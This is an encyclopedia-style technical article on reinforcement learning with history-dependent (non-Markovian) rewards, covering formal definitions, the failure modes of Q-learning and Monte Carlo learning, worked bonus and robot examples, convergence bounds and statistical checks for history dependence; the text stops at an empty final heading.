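# Reinforcement learning with history-dependent rewards

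## What a history-dependent reward is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving numbers in return. The program is the agent, the numbers are rewards, and everything the agent acts on is its environment. The agent has to find out, over many attempts, which way of acting produces the most reward, without being told which action was right.

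Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that each reward depends only on the current situation and action. A history-dependent reward also depends on earlier situations, actions or rewards. For example, if a bonus is given for beating last quarter's profit, a profit of 3 million earns the bonus when the previous quarter's profit was 2 million, but not when it was 4 million. Researchers mostly call such rewards "non-Markovian", after the mathematician Andrey Markov.

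### The standard setting

The agent and its environment interact in a loop. At step t, the agent observes the state sₜ, a description of the present situation, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment responds with a reward rₜ and a new state sₜ₊₁. Some tasks continue indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes that end and restart, like games of chess. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current observation.

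The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 at the end of a route is worth about 0.86 at the start if the route takes 15 steps and about 0.84 if it takes 17. γ can be 1 in a task of fixed, known length.

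The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). It has the Markov property, which means that given the current state and action, the earlier history gives no further information about the next state and reward. Therefore, with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, some memoryless policy is optimal, so the agent can act optimally using only the current state.

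The Markov property is a requirement on how the state is described, more than on the world. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that putting the entire past into the state always makes a process Markov. However, the size of the resulting state is a problem.

### Two ways to learn a Q-value

The agent does not normally know P or R, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. One-step Q-learning does so after every single step:

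Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The target is the reward r the agent just received plus its current estimate of the best return it can get from the next state s′. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode is over and uses the return that actually arrived:

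Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + η [ Gₜ − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A toy problem from the same survey shows the difference. Three cells lie in a column with an exit at each end, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. The agent starts with every estimate at zero, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. The first time the agent leaves by the bottom exit, Q-learning raises the value of moving down from the lowest cell to 1, and the other cells stay at zero. In the next episode the middle cell rises to 0.9, because the cell below it now has a nonzero value. The top cell reaches 0.81 one episode later. A Monte Carlo learner would have updated every cell on the route at the end of the first successful episode.

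Monte Carlo learning has two drawbacks: its estimates are noisy, because a full return adds up many random rewards, and it has to wait until the end of an episode to update them. Q-learning can update after every step and can learn from data collected by a different policy than the one it is trying to learn. With a table of values, suitably shrinking learning rates and infinitely many visits to every state and action, its estimates provably converge to the optimal Q-values. But the proof assumes an MDP. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) summarizes everything that can happen after the next step as one number attached to s′, which is only valid if s′ contains everything about the past that still matters.

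### The formal definition

A non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP, keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and changes only the reward. In place of R(s, a) there is a function of the whole history so far:

rₜ = r(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The goal is still to maximise the expected return. An MDP is the special case in which r depends only on the last state and action. In an NMRDP, the best action may depend on the whole history, so a policy maps histories, rather than just states, to actions.

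Papers differ slightly in what they count as history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) lets the reward depend on the sequence of states but not on the actions. Its smallest example has two states. From the starting state, one action leads to the other state with probability 0.1, and another action does so with probability 0.5. Once there, the agent can stay or go back. It earns a reward only the first time it arrives. No function R(s, a) can reproduce this, because the same state reached by the same action is rewarded on one occasion and not on the next.

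The fully general definition is too broad to use. With ten states and four actions, there are 40¹⁰ (about 10¹⁶) possible ten-step histories, and r could assign each one an unrelated number. Gaon and Brafman (2020) also criticize the definition's infinite structure in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. Practical work therefore uses rewards for which a short summary of the past is enough, such as a running total or whether a request is still open.

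The idea goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They worked on planning, where the model is known in advance, and argued that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. A rich enough state can in principle restore the Markov property, but they noted that building one by hand is often difficult. They proposed writing the reward in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously" and "at some time in the past", and gave an algorithm that turns this description into an equivalent MDP. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, also credit them with the abbreviation NMRDP.

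The restriction to rewards was deliberate. In the follow-up *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) wrote that the earlier paper had considered only history-dependent rewards, and they extended the treatment to actions whose effects depend on history. The name NMRDP still refers to the narrower case, in which state transitions are Markovian and only the reward depends on history.

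### What it is easily confused with

A reward can be delayed without being history-dependent. In the column of three cells, the agent may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, but the reward is still Markovian because stepping out of the bottom exit gives 1 whatever route the agent took. Delay makes it hard to work out which earlier action deserves the credit, and ordinary reinforcement learning exists largely to solve that problem.

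The two can occur together, though. Pendrith and McGarity's 1997 workshop paper, *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, describes a problem with two steps and two actions, 0 and 1, at each. Both actions at the first step lead to the same state and give no reward. At the second step, action 1 gives a reward of 2 if the agent also chose 1 at the first step, and −2 if it chose 0. Action 0 gives 0 if the agent first chose 1, and 1 if it first chose 0. All the reward comes at the second step, but the problem is non-Markovian because the reward for the second action depends on the first.

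A history-dependent reward rule stays fixed, unlike one that drifts with time. An identical run of quarters earns the same reward whenever it happens, or has the same odds if chance plays a part. Suppose instead that a company raises its bonus from 10 to 12 in January. The rule has changed, so an identical run would earn one amount in December and another in January. An agent unaware of the change would see different rewards for the same action in the same state, as it would under a history-dependent rule. A learner can cope with slow drift by giving recent rewards more weight than old ones, but this doesn't supply the missing history that a history-dependent reward relies on, such as last quarter's profit.

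Then there is hidden state that affects the dynamics, the usual subject of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A robot in a maze sees a door, and several places in the maze have a door that looks just like it. Where the robot really is determines what it will run into next, so it cannot even predict its next observation properly. In an NMRDP the agent sees the whole of the state that drives the transitions. Forgetting the past costs it nothing in predicting the next state and may cost it a great deal in predicting the next reward. The missing information also consists of things that have already passed in front of the agent, so an agent that kept the right notes would have no need to guess. (One can still choose to model those notes as a hidden variable, and that is sometimes useful.)

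These cases can be hard to distinguish using only a log of states, actions and rewards. Pendrith and McGarity list changing environments and partial observation among the reasons people routinely apply standard methods to problems without the Markov property.

### Where such rewards come up

Profit bonuses are the most familiar example of a history-dependent reward. Any contract that pays for improvement, rather than the level of performance, needs a baseline from the past, which a description of the firm's present position usually doesn't include.

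Service tasks have the same structure. Gaon and Brafman use a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, a delivery requested ten minutes ago looks the same as one nobody requested. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A second pill within the eight hours should bring a penalty, so the value of handing one over depends on when the patient took the last one.

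When resources are divided over time, a reward for fairness can depend on past allocations. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each throughout. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total. The gap between the countries' running totals stays at zero under the second plan, but under the first it is 20,000 after one month, then 40,000, 20,000 and zero. If a regulator scores fairness every month, the score for a shipment to A depends on every shipment before it. Alamdari and colleagues mention that COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme, allocated doses using an algorithm that took past allocations as an input.

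Judging only the final outcome does not always remove the dependence on history. Their other example has 24 doughnuts to share among three children, who eat each one almost as soon as they get it. By the end the doughnuts are gone, and the state does not show how many each child got. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, a 2025 follow-up, describes it as settled in the field that fairness across a sequence of decisions requires memory, and examines how quickly that memory may fade.

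### The bonus example

A version of the profit bonus problem with only two quarters per episode is small enough to work through by hand. Profit in quarter 1 is either 0 or 4. In quarter 2 the agent chooses between a steady plan, which earns 2 for certain, and a gamble, which earns 6 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The firm pays a bonus of 10 in quarter 2 if that quarter's profit strictly exceeds quarter 1's. The reward in each quarter is that quarter's profit plus any bonus, with no discounting (γ = 1).

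| Outcome in quarter 2 | Reward if quarter 1 profit was 0 | Reward if quarter 1 profit was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan, profit 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Gamble succeeds, profit 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Gamble fails, profit 0 | 0 | 0 |

History changes the reward in only one row of the table, the steady plan, which is worth 12 after a bad quarter and 2 after a good one. A successful gamble beats both baselines and a failed gamble beats neither, so their rewards are the same after either kind of quarter.

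When the agent chooses, it sees only which quarter it is, so the state is "quarter 1" or "quarter 2". Quarter 2 always follows quarter 1, so the transitions are trivially Markovian. The agent receives the quarter 1 profit as a reward, but a memoryless policy can't access that profit in quarter 2.

The example has two versions, which differ in how the quarter 1 profit is determined. In the luck version, a fair coin toss sets the profit to 0 or 4, and the agent has nothing to decide until quarter 2. A memoryless agent has two fixed plans, steady or gamble. An agent that remembers the profit has four, because it can choose steady or gamble separately for each coin result. In the choice version, the agent determines the quarter 1 profit by choosing "push", which earns 4, or "ease", which earns 0.

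The choice version fits the formal definition because the quarter 1 action determines the quarter 1 profit. The luck version needs a small extension because the coin's result doesn't appear in the states or actions. The history has to include past rewards too, so the quarter 2 reward becomes r(s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁). The coin sets the baseline in the luck version, whereas the agent sets it in the choice version by choosing push or ease. If the agent earns 4 now, it raises the baseline it will have to beat one quarter later.

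## What goes wrong when the agent ignores the history

Training on a history-dependent reward rarely produces an obvious error. The value estimates usually settle, but the resulting policy may be poor. The bonus example shows two separate causes. In the luck version, the agent lacks information it needs. In the choice version, it could act optimally without memory, but a standard algorithm still learns the wrong plan.

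### Values averaged over histories

In the luck version, where a coin sets the quarter 1 profit, the steady plan earns 12 after a profit of 0 and 2 after a profit of 4. The gamble earns 16 with probability 0.25, or 4 on average, in both cases. An agent that remembers the profit chooses the steady plan after 0 and the gamble after 4, so it earns (12 + 4)/2 = 8 on average.

A memoryless agent has a single estimate for the steady plan. The plan yields 12 half the time and 2 the other half, so the estimate settles at 7, a reward the plan never yields. Since 7 is more than the 4 from the alternative, the agent always plays steady and averages 7 in quarter 2. No memoryless policy does better, so more training would not recover the point lost by ignoring the history.

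The coffee robot from the previous section has the same problem. Gaon and Brafman point out that if it ignores past requests, it may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making coffee takes.

The averages also depend on how often each history occurs in the data. If a share p of first quarters are high, the steady plan averages 12(1 − p) + 2p = 12 − 10p, while the gamble still averages 4. The agent therefore prefers the gamble once p exceeds 0.8.

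| Share of high first quarters | Steady plan | Gamble | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |

This makes old data risky. Many agents learn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Suppose the buffer dates from a boom in which 90 per cent of first quarters were high, and the odds have since returned to 50 per cent while the bonus rule has stayed the same. The agent learns to gamble and earns 4 in quarter 2, when the steady plan would now earn 7. If the agent had recorded the quarter 1 profit with each experience, its estimates of 12 and 2 would have been right in both periods.

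Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved a general version of this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, which studies agents that treat an incomplete observation as if it were the full state. If such an agent collects data with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, Q-learning still converges, but its estimates weight each hidden state by how often that policy encounters it. In an MDP, Q-learning would converge to the same estimates under any sufficiently exploratory policy.

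### Bootstrapping cuts the credit

In the choice version, where the agent either pushes for a quarter 1 profit of 4 or eases off for 0, the four possible plans have these expected totals:

| Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | Steady | 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Push | Gamble | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Push | Steady | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Ease | Gamble | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The best plan gives up 4 in the first quarter to guarantee a bonus of 10 in the second. It needs no memory, because last quarter's profit is already known if the agent always eases. The next section discusses whether a firm should want an agent to underperform on purpose, which is a question about the objective.

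One-step Q-learning can't keep to this plan even if it starts there. Suppose the agent's estimates for quarter 2 are 12 for steady and 4 for the gamble, which are correct as long as it eases. Its targets for quarter 1 are then:

- ease: 0 + max(12, 4) = 12
- push: 4 + max(12, 4) = 16

So the agent switches to push. The steady plan now yields a reward of 2, and its estimate falls from 12 towards 2. Once the estimate drops below 4, the agent switches to the gamble. The quarter 1 targets become 0 + 4 = 4 for ease and 4 + 4 = 8 for push. The agent therefore stays with push and gamble, for a total of 8.

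Both quarter 1 actions lead to the same state, "quarter 2", so both targets contain the same estimate of future reward. The target for push is therefore exactly 4 higher, whatever that estimate is. The benefit of easing appears only in the quarter 2 reward, which Q-learning credits to the steady plan.

The total of 8 assumes that the agent mostly follows its own estimates. If it picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, it still pushes in 95 per cent of episodes, the steady plan averages 2.5, and the gamble still looks better. The outcome is worse if the agent learns from a log in which someone chose both actions by coin toss. Monte Carlo learning does much better with the same log:

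| Estimate from the random log | One-step Q-learning | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | 0 + 7 = 7 | (12 + 4)/2 = 8 |
| Push | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + (2 + 4)/2 = 7 |
| Steady | 7 | 7 |
| Gamble | 4 | 4 |
| Plan with the highest estimates | Push, steady | Ease, steady |
| Expected total of that plan | 6 | 12 |

Monte Carlo learning credits quarter 1 with the total that actually followed, so easing gets its share of the credit for the bonus. The optimum, easing and playing steady, is stable because any single change lowers the total. Pushing instead of easing would lower it from 12 to 6, and gambling instead of playing steady would lower it to 4.

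However, pushing and gambling is also stable. Easing instead of pushing lowers the total from 8 to 4 if the agent still gambles, and playing steady instead of gambling lowers it to 6 if the agent still pushes. The agent would have to change both decisions together to reach 12. A Monte Carlo learner that settles into pushing and gambling early can therefore stay at 8, which is a reason to explore widely at the start.

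### Pendrith and McGarity's theorem

Pendrith and McGarity worked out when an optimal memoryless policy is stable in this sense. They call a policy a learning equilibrium for a given algorithm if it stays the same once the algorithm's estimates have settled at the values they are expected to have under that policy. Their theorem covers processes that become Markovian once the full history is known, with finitely many observations and actions. It states that every optimal memoryless policy is a learning equilibrium if two conditions hold:

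- The return is undiscounted (γ = 1).
- The agent learns from actual returns, using first-visit Monte Carlo learning, which counts the return from the first time an observation occurs in each episode.

The proof compares two policies π and π′ that differ only in what they do at one observation s. Nothing changes before the agent first reaches s, so the difference in total value is

J(π′) − J(π) = P(s) [V^π′(s) − V^π(s)]

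Here J is the expected return of the whole policy, P(s) is the probability of ever reaching s, and V(s) is the average return from the first visit to s onwards. If a change to the policy at s had a higher Monte Carlo estimate, it would also raise J. No change can raise J for an optimal policy, so an optimal policy is stable.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the optimum. In the two-step problem from the previous section, choosing action 1 twice earns 2, but choosing action 0 twice is also an equilibrium and earns only 1. The bonus example has the same structure, with 12 and 8 in place of 2 and 1.

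Pendrith and McGarity also give a counterexample for each condition. For discounting, they use a process with two equally likely starting points, A and B, that lead to the same final choice. The route from A takes two steps and the route from B takes one. Suppose γ = 0.5, action 0 pays 1.5 after A and 1 after B, and action 1 pays 0 after A and 2 after B. At the final choice, action 0 averages 1.25 and action 1 averages 1, so a Monte Carlo learner picks action 0. Discounted back to the start, though, action 0 is worth (0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1)/2 ≈ 0.44 and action 1 is worth (0.5 × 2)/2 = 0.5. The rewards after A arrive later and should count for less, but the average at the final choice doesn't account for how long each route took.

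The two-step problem also shows how bootstrapping can fail. Neither first action earns anything by itself and both lead to the same observation, so one-step Q-learning values them equally and eventually chooses each about half the time. At the second step, action 0 then averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and action 1 averages (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. The agent therefore switches to action 0 at that step and abandons the optimal policy, even if it started with it. This happens at any discount factor.

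Looking a few steps further ahead before bootstrapping does not solve the problem in general. In the bonus example, a two-step return avoids the failure because it reaches the end of the episode and so equals the Monte Carlo return. But for any fixed number of steps n, adding n − 1 uneventful steps between the two decisions makes the method fail again.

The same goes for TD(λ), which blends one-step bootstrapping (λ = 0) with Monte Carlo returns (λ = 1). In Pendrith and McGarity's example, the agent can leave for a fixed reward or continue through a state that pays 1 if the agent came from this starting point and 0 if it came from another. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the estimate for continuing is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the agent would leave for a reward of 0.97 even though continuing earns 1.

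These counterexamples rule out a general guarantee, but bootstrapping can work well on a particular problem. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 2001) cites experiments by Loch and Singh in which Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that blends returns in the same way, often performed very well under partial observation. Gaon and Brafman got mixed results with a simulated robot that cleaned stains and picked up fruit on a grid. In some scenarios a memoryless learner beat methods that learned a memory, because the rewarded route never required two different actions in the same state. In their preliminary tests, this became much less likely as the problem grew.

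### When the best memoryless policy is random

Suppose an agent always sees the same state, chooses between actions A and B at every step, and earns a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that always makes the same choice earns 0 per step. An agent that chooses A with probability p, independently each time, earns 2p(1 − p) per step on average, which peaks at 0.5 when p is one half. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn 1 per step.

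In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is deterministic, so Q-learning loses nothing by always taking the action with the highest estimate. In the alternation problem, however, the best memoryless policy is a fair coin toss, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot follow it.

This version of the example from Singh and colleagues gives a reward of R for switching actions and −R for repeating one. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy that always chooses the same action receives 1 once and −1 on every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing by coin toss has an expected return of 0, and alternating returns at least 8. These gaps grow without bound as R increases. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no basis for the general hope that performance declines only gradually as a problem becomes less Markovian, because confusing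 just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount.

Gaon and Brafman saw such a failure in a simple experiment where an agent chose among several slot-machine arms. One reward rule paid out only when the agent played arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. Ordinary Q-learning settles on a single arm, so it earns nothing. A random policy that plays arm 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 3 otherwise would complete the sequence about 1.3 times in a 20-step episode, while an agent with memory can complete it four times.

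Randomness helps only if the agent can meet the same observation more than once in an episode. In the bonus example, each quarter occurs once, so the expected total is linear in each choice's probability. It therefore reaches its maximum when that probability is 0 or 1, so some fixed choice is always at least as good as a random one.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling cite Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The meaning of "best" can also be unclear under discounting, because Singh and colleagues show that a change of policy can raise the value of one observation while lowering that of another. They recommend judging memoryless policies by average reward per step instead. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh (1998) tested methods for learning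 random policies, partly because methods that reconstruct the hidden state require a lot of computation.

### How large the error can be

Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, analysed Q-learning for an agent whose state is any finite summary of the past. The agent treats the summary as Markovian even though it may not be. They proved that the estimates converge with probability one to the solution of

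Q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The terms r̄ and q are the average reward and the average transition probabilities over all the histories that the agent's summary lumps together. In the luck version, the 7 for the steady plan is such an average. The proof assumes that the agent follows a fixed, partly random policy while it learns, that the statistics of the process don't change over time, and that every state and action keeps coming up.

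They also bound the difference between these estimates and the values that an agent with the full history would compute. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and knowing the full history never shifts the probabilities of the next observation by more than ε in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event). The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1, while the largest possible value is 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative because it equals the largest possible value, 100.

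A tighter bound holds for an NMRDP. The history affects only the reward, so the transition part of their argument drops out and the error is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest gap between the averaged reward r̄(s, a) and the expected reward given the full history. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 1 out of 100. Small history effects are therefore fairly harmless in an NMRDP unless the horizon is very long. In the bonus example δ is large, because with equal numbers of high and low first quarters, the steady plan's average of 7 is off by 5 in both cases.

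These bounds hold in the limit of unlimited data. With finite training, Chandak and colleagues find an error term that would not arise in an MDP. It vanishes eventually, but they could not give a good bound on how quickly without further assumptions.

Later work has extended the convergence results to more algorithms. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives a general convergence theorem. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) covers regularised Q-learning, which adds a term that smooths the choice between actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) replaces the table of values with an approximating function and shows that the algorithm reaches the same limit as it would in a suitably averaged MDP.

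Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a reward is Markovian. Proving that the resulting policy is good is harder than proving convergence. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that a soft version of Q-learning converges, but notes that bounding the loss in value requires structure that a general non-Markovian environment lacks. One example is a POMDP in which the agent's errors in tracking the hidden state shrink over time.

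Several of these proofs also assume that the policy collecting the data stays fixed. An agent that acts on its changing estimates keeps altering the averages it learns from. In Pendrith and McGarity's two-step problem, such an agent ends up switching back and forth between two policies.

### Checking logs for history dependence

The simplest check for history dependence is to group logged steps by state, action and next state, and see whether the reward within a group still varies with earlier events. The grouping includes the next state because many environments give a reward for reaching a particular state, such as a goal. Otherwise, an action that doesn't always lead to the same state would appear to have an inconsistent reward.

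In the luck version, the steady group contains rewards of 12 and 2, and the quarter 1 profit always predicts which one occurs. The gamble group contains rewards of 16 and 0, but 25% of them are 16 after either quarter 1 profit, so the variation is due to chance. When the data are less clear-cut, one can shuffle the earlier events among the steps in a group many times and count how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. Gaon and Brafman warn that random Markovian rewards are hard to distinguish from history-dependent ones, and expect that doing so will take more exploration and a comparison of competing explanations.

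Grouping steps by state doesn't work when states are continuous, because hardly any two steps share the same state. The Markov property is a set of conditional independence claims, and *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that these are much harder to test when the conditioning variables are continuous. Adding past steps to the state makes the problem worse. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal test for decision data, because an earlier test for time series would perform poorly with many state variables.

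A more practical option is to train two models to predict the reward and score both on held-out episodes. One receives only the current state, action and next state. The other is a recurrent network that also receives everything earlier in the episode, including past rewards. The held-out data should be whole episodes rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps of the same episode resemble each other.

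In the luck version, with the quarter 2 action chosen at random, the best memoryless prediction is 7 for the steady plan, with a mean squared error of 25, and 4 for the gamble, with an error of 48. The average error is 36.5. A model given the quarter 1 profit predicts the steady plan perfectly but does no better on the gamble, so its average error is 24, about a third lower.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar comparison on observations. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A simpler model then tests whether the two preceding steps help to explain the remaining errors. Mysore added noise that carried over from one step to the next, in increasing amounts, to 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The violation score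 rose with the amount of carry-over in seven of them, as it should, but fell in eight. In those eight, the flexible model had already learned the pattern in the noise, so the simpler model had nothing left to detect. Comparing the two reward predictors directly avoids this problem, which comes from fitting the models in two stages, but it gives more false alarms if the memoryless model is too simple for the task.

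The score also depends on which policy collected the data. In one of Mysore's experiments, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart without seeing any velocities. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy but only 0.002 on data from a random one. The missing velocities were a serious problem, since a memoryless policy earned a return of 43 out of 500, while a policy that also saw the two previous observations earned the full 500.

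Another check compares the values an agent learns for the same policy by bootstrapping and by Monte Carlo learning. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. They proved that the two sets of values agree in every MDP, and that if they disagree for one memoryless policy, they disagree for almost all of them. In the choice version, if the agent picks both actions at random, bootstrapping values push at 9.5 and ease at 5.5, while Monte Carlo learning gives 7 and 8. The gap of 2.5 for each action shows that something is missing from the state.

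The two methods can agree even when the agent would benefit from memory. In the luck version, they give identical values for every memoryless policy, because the agent cannot influence the coin and the average for quarter 2 correctly predicts what follows quarter 1, but remembering the profit still adds a point to the return. Allen and colleagues describe a different case that the comparison misses, in which the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up or down depending on whether they match. Every observation has an average return of zero, so the gap between the methods is also zero. Adding a single randomly set bit of memory was usually enough to reveal a gap.

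None of these checks can detect an effect that never appears in the data. If a firm has always pushed in quarter 1, every baseline in its logs is 4 and the steady plan always yields a reward of 2. The logs are then consistent with a Markovian reward, however many years they cover. If the firm eased and then played steady in even one episode, it would get a reward of 12.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that this can happen even when the logs cover every memory state. In their example, a maze agent sees a cue and can then either wait or run to the far end. In one candidate model the cue determines what the agent finds there, and in the other it makes no difference. An agent that always waits visits every memory state of the first model, but its data never favour either model. For any two finite models written out in full,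 their algorithm determines whether data from a given policy could ever distinguish them. If data from a proposed new policy could, the algorithm also identifies the situation and action that would distinguish them. Random exploration can be a slow substitute, since with two options at each step, the chance of taking a required sequence of d actions is about 1 in 2ᵈ.

### Ruling out noise, drift and hidden dynamics

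When the recurrent reward predictor does better, a history-dependent reward is one possible explanation. Repeating the test with the next state as the target instead of the reward can help narrow down the cause, as can giving both reward predictors the date or episode number.

| Cause | Does history improve reward prediction? | Does history improve next-state prediction? | Does adding the date remove the improvement? |
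|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the reward | No | No | Nothing to remove |
| Slow drift in the reward rule | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Hidden state in the dynamics | Often | Yes | No |
| History-dependent reward | Yes | No | No |

Drift is easy to mistake for history dependence, because recent rewards show which rule currently applies. In the earlier example of a bonus that rises from 10 to 12, a model that has just seen a bonus of 12 will predict the next one better than a model that hasn't. The date provides the same information without any history. A direct test is to compare the rewards of identical episodes from different months.

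If history improves both predictions, the environment has hidden dynamics and may also have a history-dependent reward. The table can't separate a history-dependent reward from a hidden variable that persists and affects only the reward, such as a customer's unstated taste. In both cases, past rewards are informative and an agent would benefit from memory.

### History dependence added by accident

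Engineers sometimes make a Markovian reward history-dependent by accident, often by adding a novelty bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, the same action in the same state earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. If the visit counter resets every episode, the bonus depends on the agent's path since the episode began. If the counter runs through all of training, the bonus barely changes within an episode and looks more like a slow drift in the reward function.

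Running reward normalisation has a similar effect. Many training programs divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards so far, to keep the numbers in a convenient range. A raw reward of 10 becomes 5 when the running standard deviation is 2, and 1 when it is 10. If the program also subtracts the running average, it rewards the agent for exceeding its own past average, much as the profit bonus does. A replay buffer that stores normalised rewards mixes values from different times, which are on different scales. Storing raw rewards and applying the current scale to the whole batch avoids that inconsistency.

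Robot controllers often include a penalty for jerky movement, calculated from the difference between the current action and the last one. The penalty depends on history unless the state includes the last action. A reward for the change in a score depends on history if the state leaves out the previous score, and so does a checkpoint bonus that the agent can collect only once.

It can also happen when someone simplifies the state without changing the reward, for instance by removing a flag for open requests from the coffee robot's state.

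## Deciding whether the objective should depend on the past

Giving an agent memory makes it better at earning the reward as written. This helps only if the reward measures what the designer cares about, so the designer has to decide whether it does before choosing a method.

Sometimes the objective should depend on the past. A second pill is dangerous within eight hours of the first, so a care robot that earns the same reward for giving either one has the wrong objective. A running reward normaliser also makes the reward depend on history, but this dependence serves no goal. The profit bonus is harder to judge because the firm intended a comparison with the past but may not like the behaviour it encourages.

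### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that changing the reward for the existing state is sometimes not enough to avoid the need for memory.

Suppose a security robot guards either the north or the south gate each morning, and again each evening. It should cover both gates every day, in either order, and its state is just the time of day. Let N₁ and S₁ be the rewards for guarding the north and south gates in the morning, and N₂ and S₂ the rewards in the evening. The four possible plans have these totals:

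| Plan | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| North, then south | Yes | N₁ + S₂ |
| South, then north | Yes | S₁ + N₂ |
| North both times | No | N₁ + N₂ |
| South both times | No | S₁ + S₂ |

The two acceptable totals add up to N₁ + S₁ + N₂ + S₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable plans worth more than both unacceptable ones. If the state also recorded the morning's gate, a reward of 1 for guarding the other gate in the evening would be enough.

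Abel and colleagues' own version has two abstract states and requires a different action in each. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They proved that some tasks have no matching Markovian reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting Markovian rewards could express only some of them. For a finite environment that the designer can write out in full, their polynomial-time algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

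The result depends on accepting more than one policy. If the designer requires the robot to guard the north gate first, a reward of 1 for guarding north in the morning and 1 for guarding south in the evening is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markovian reward can make any single deterministic memoryless policy optimal. Fixing the order is often the simplest solution, but it fails if a blocked road sometimes forces the robot to the south gate in the morning.

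### Combining objectives

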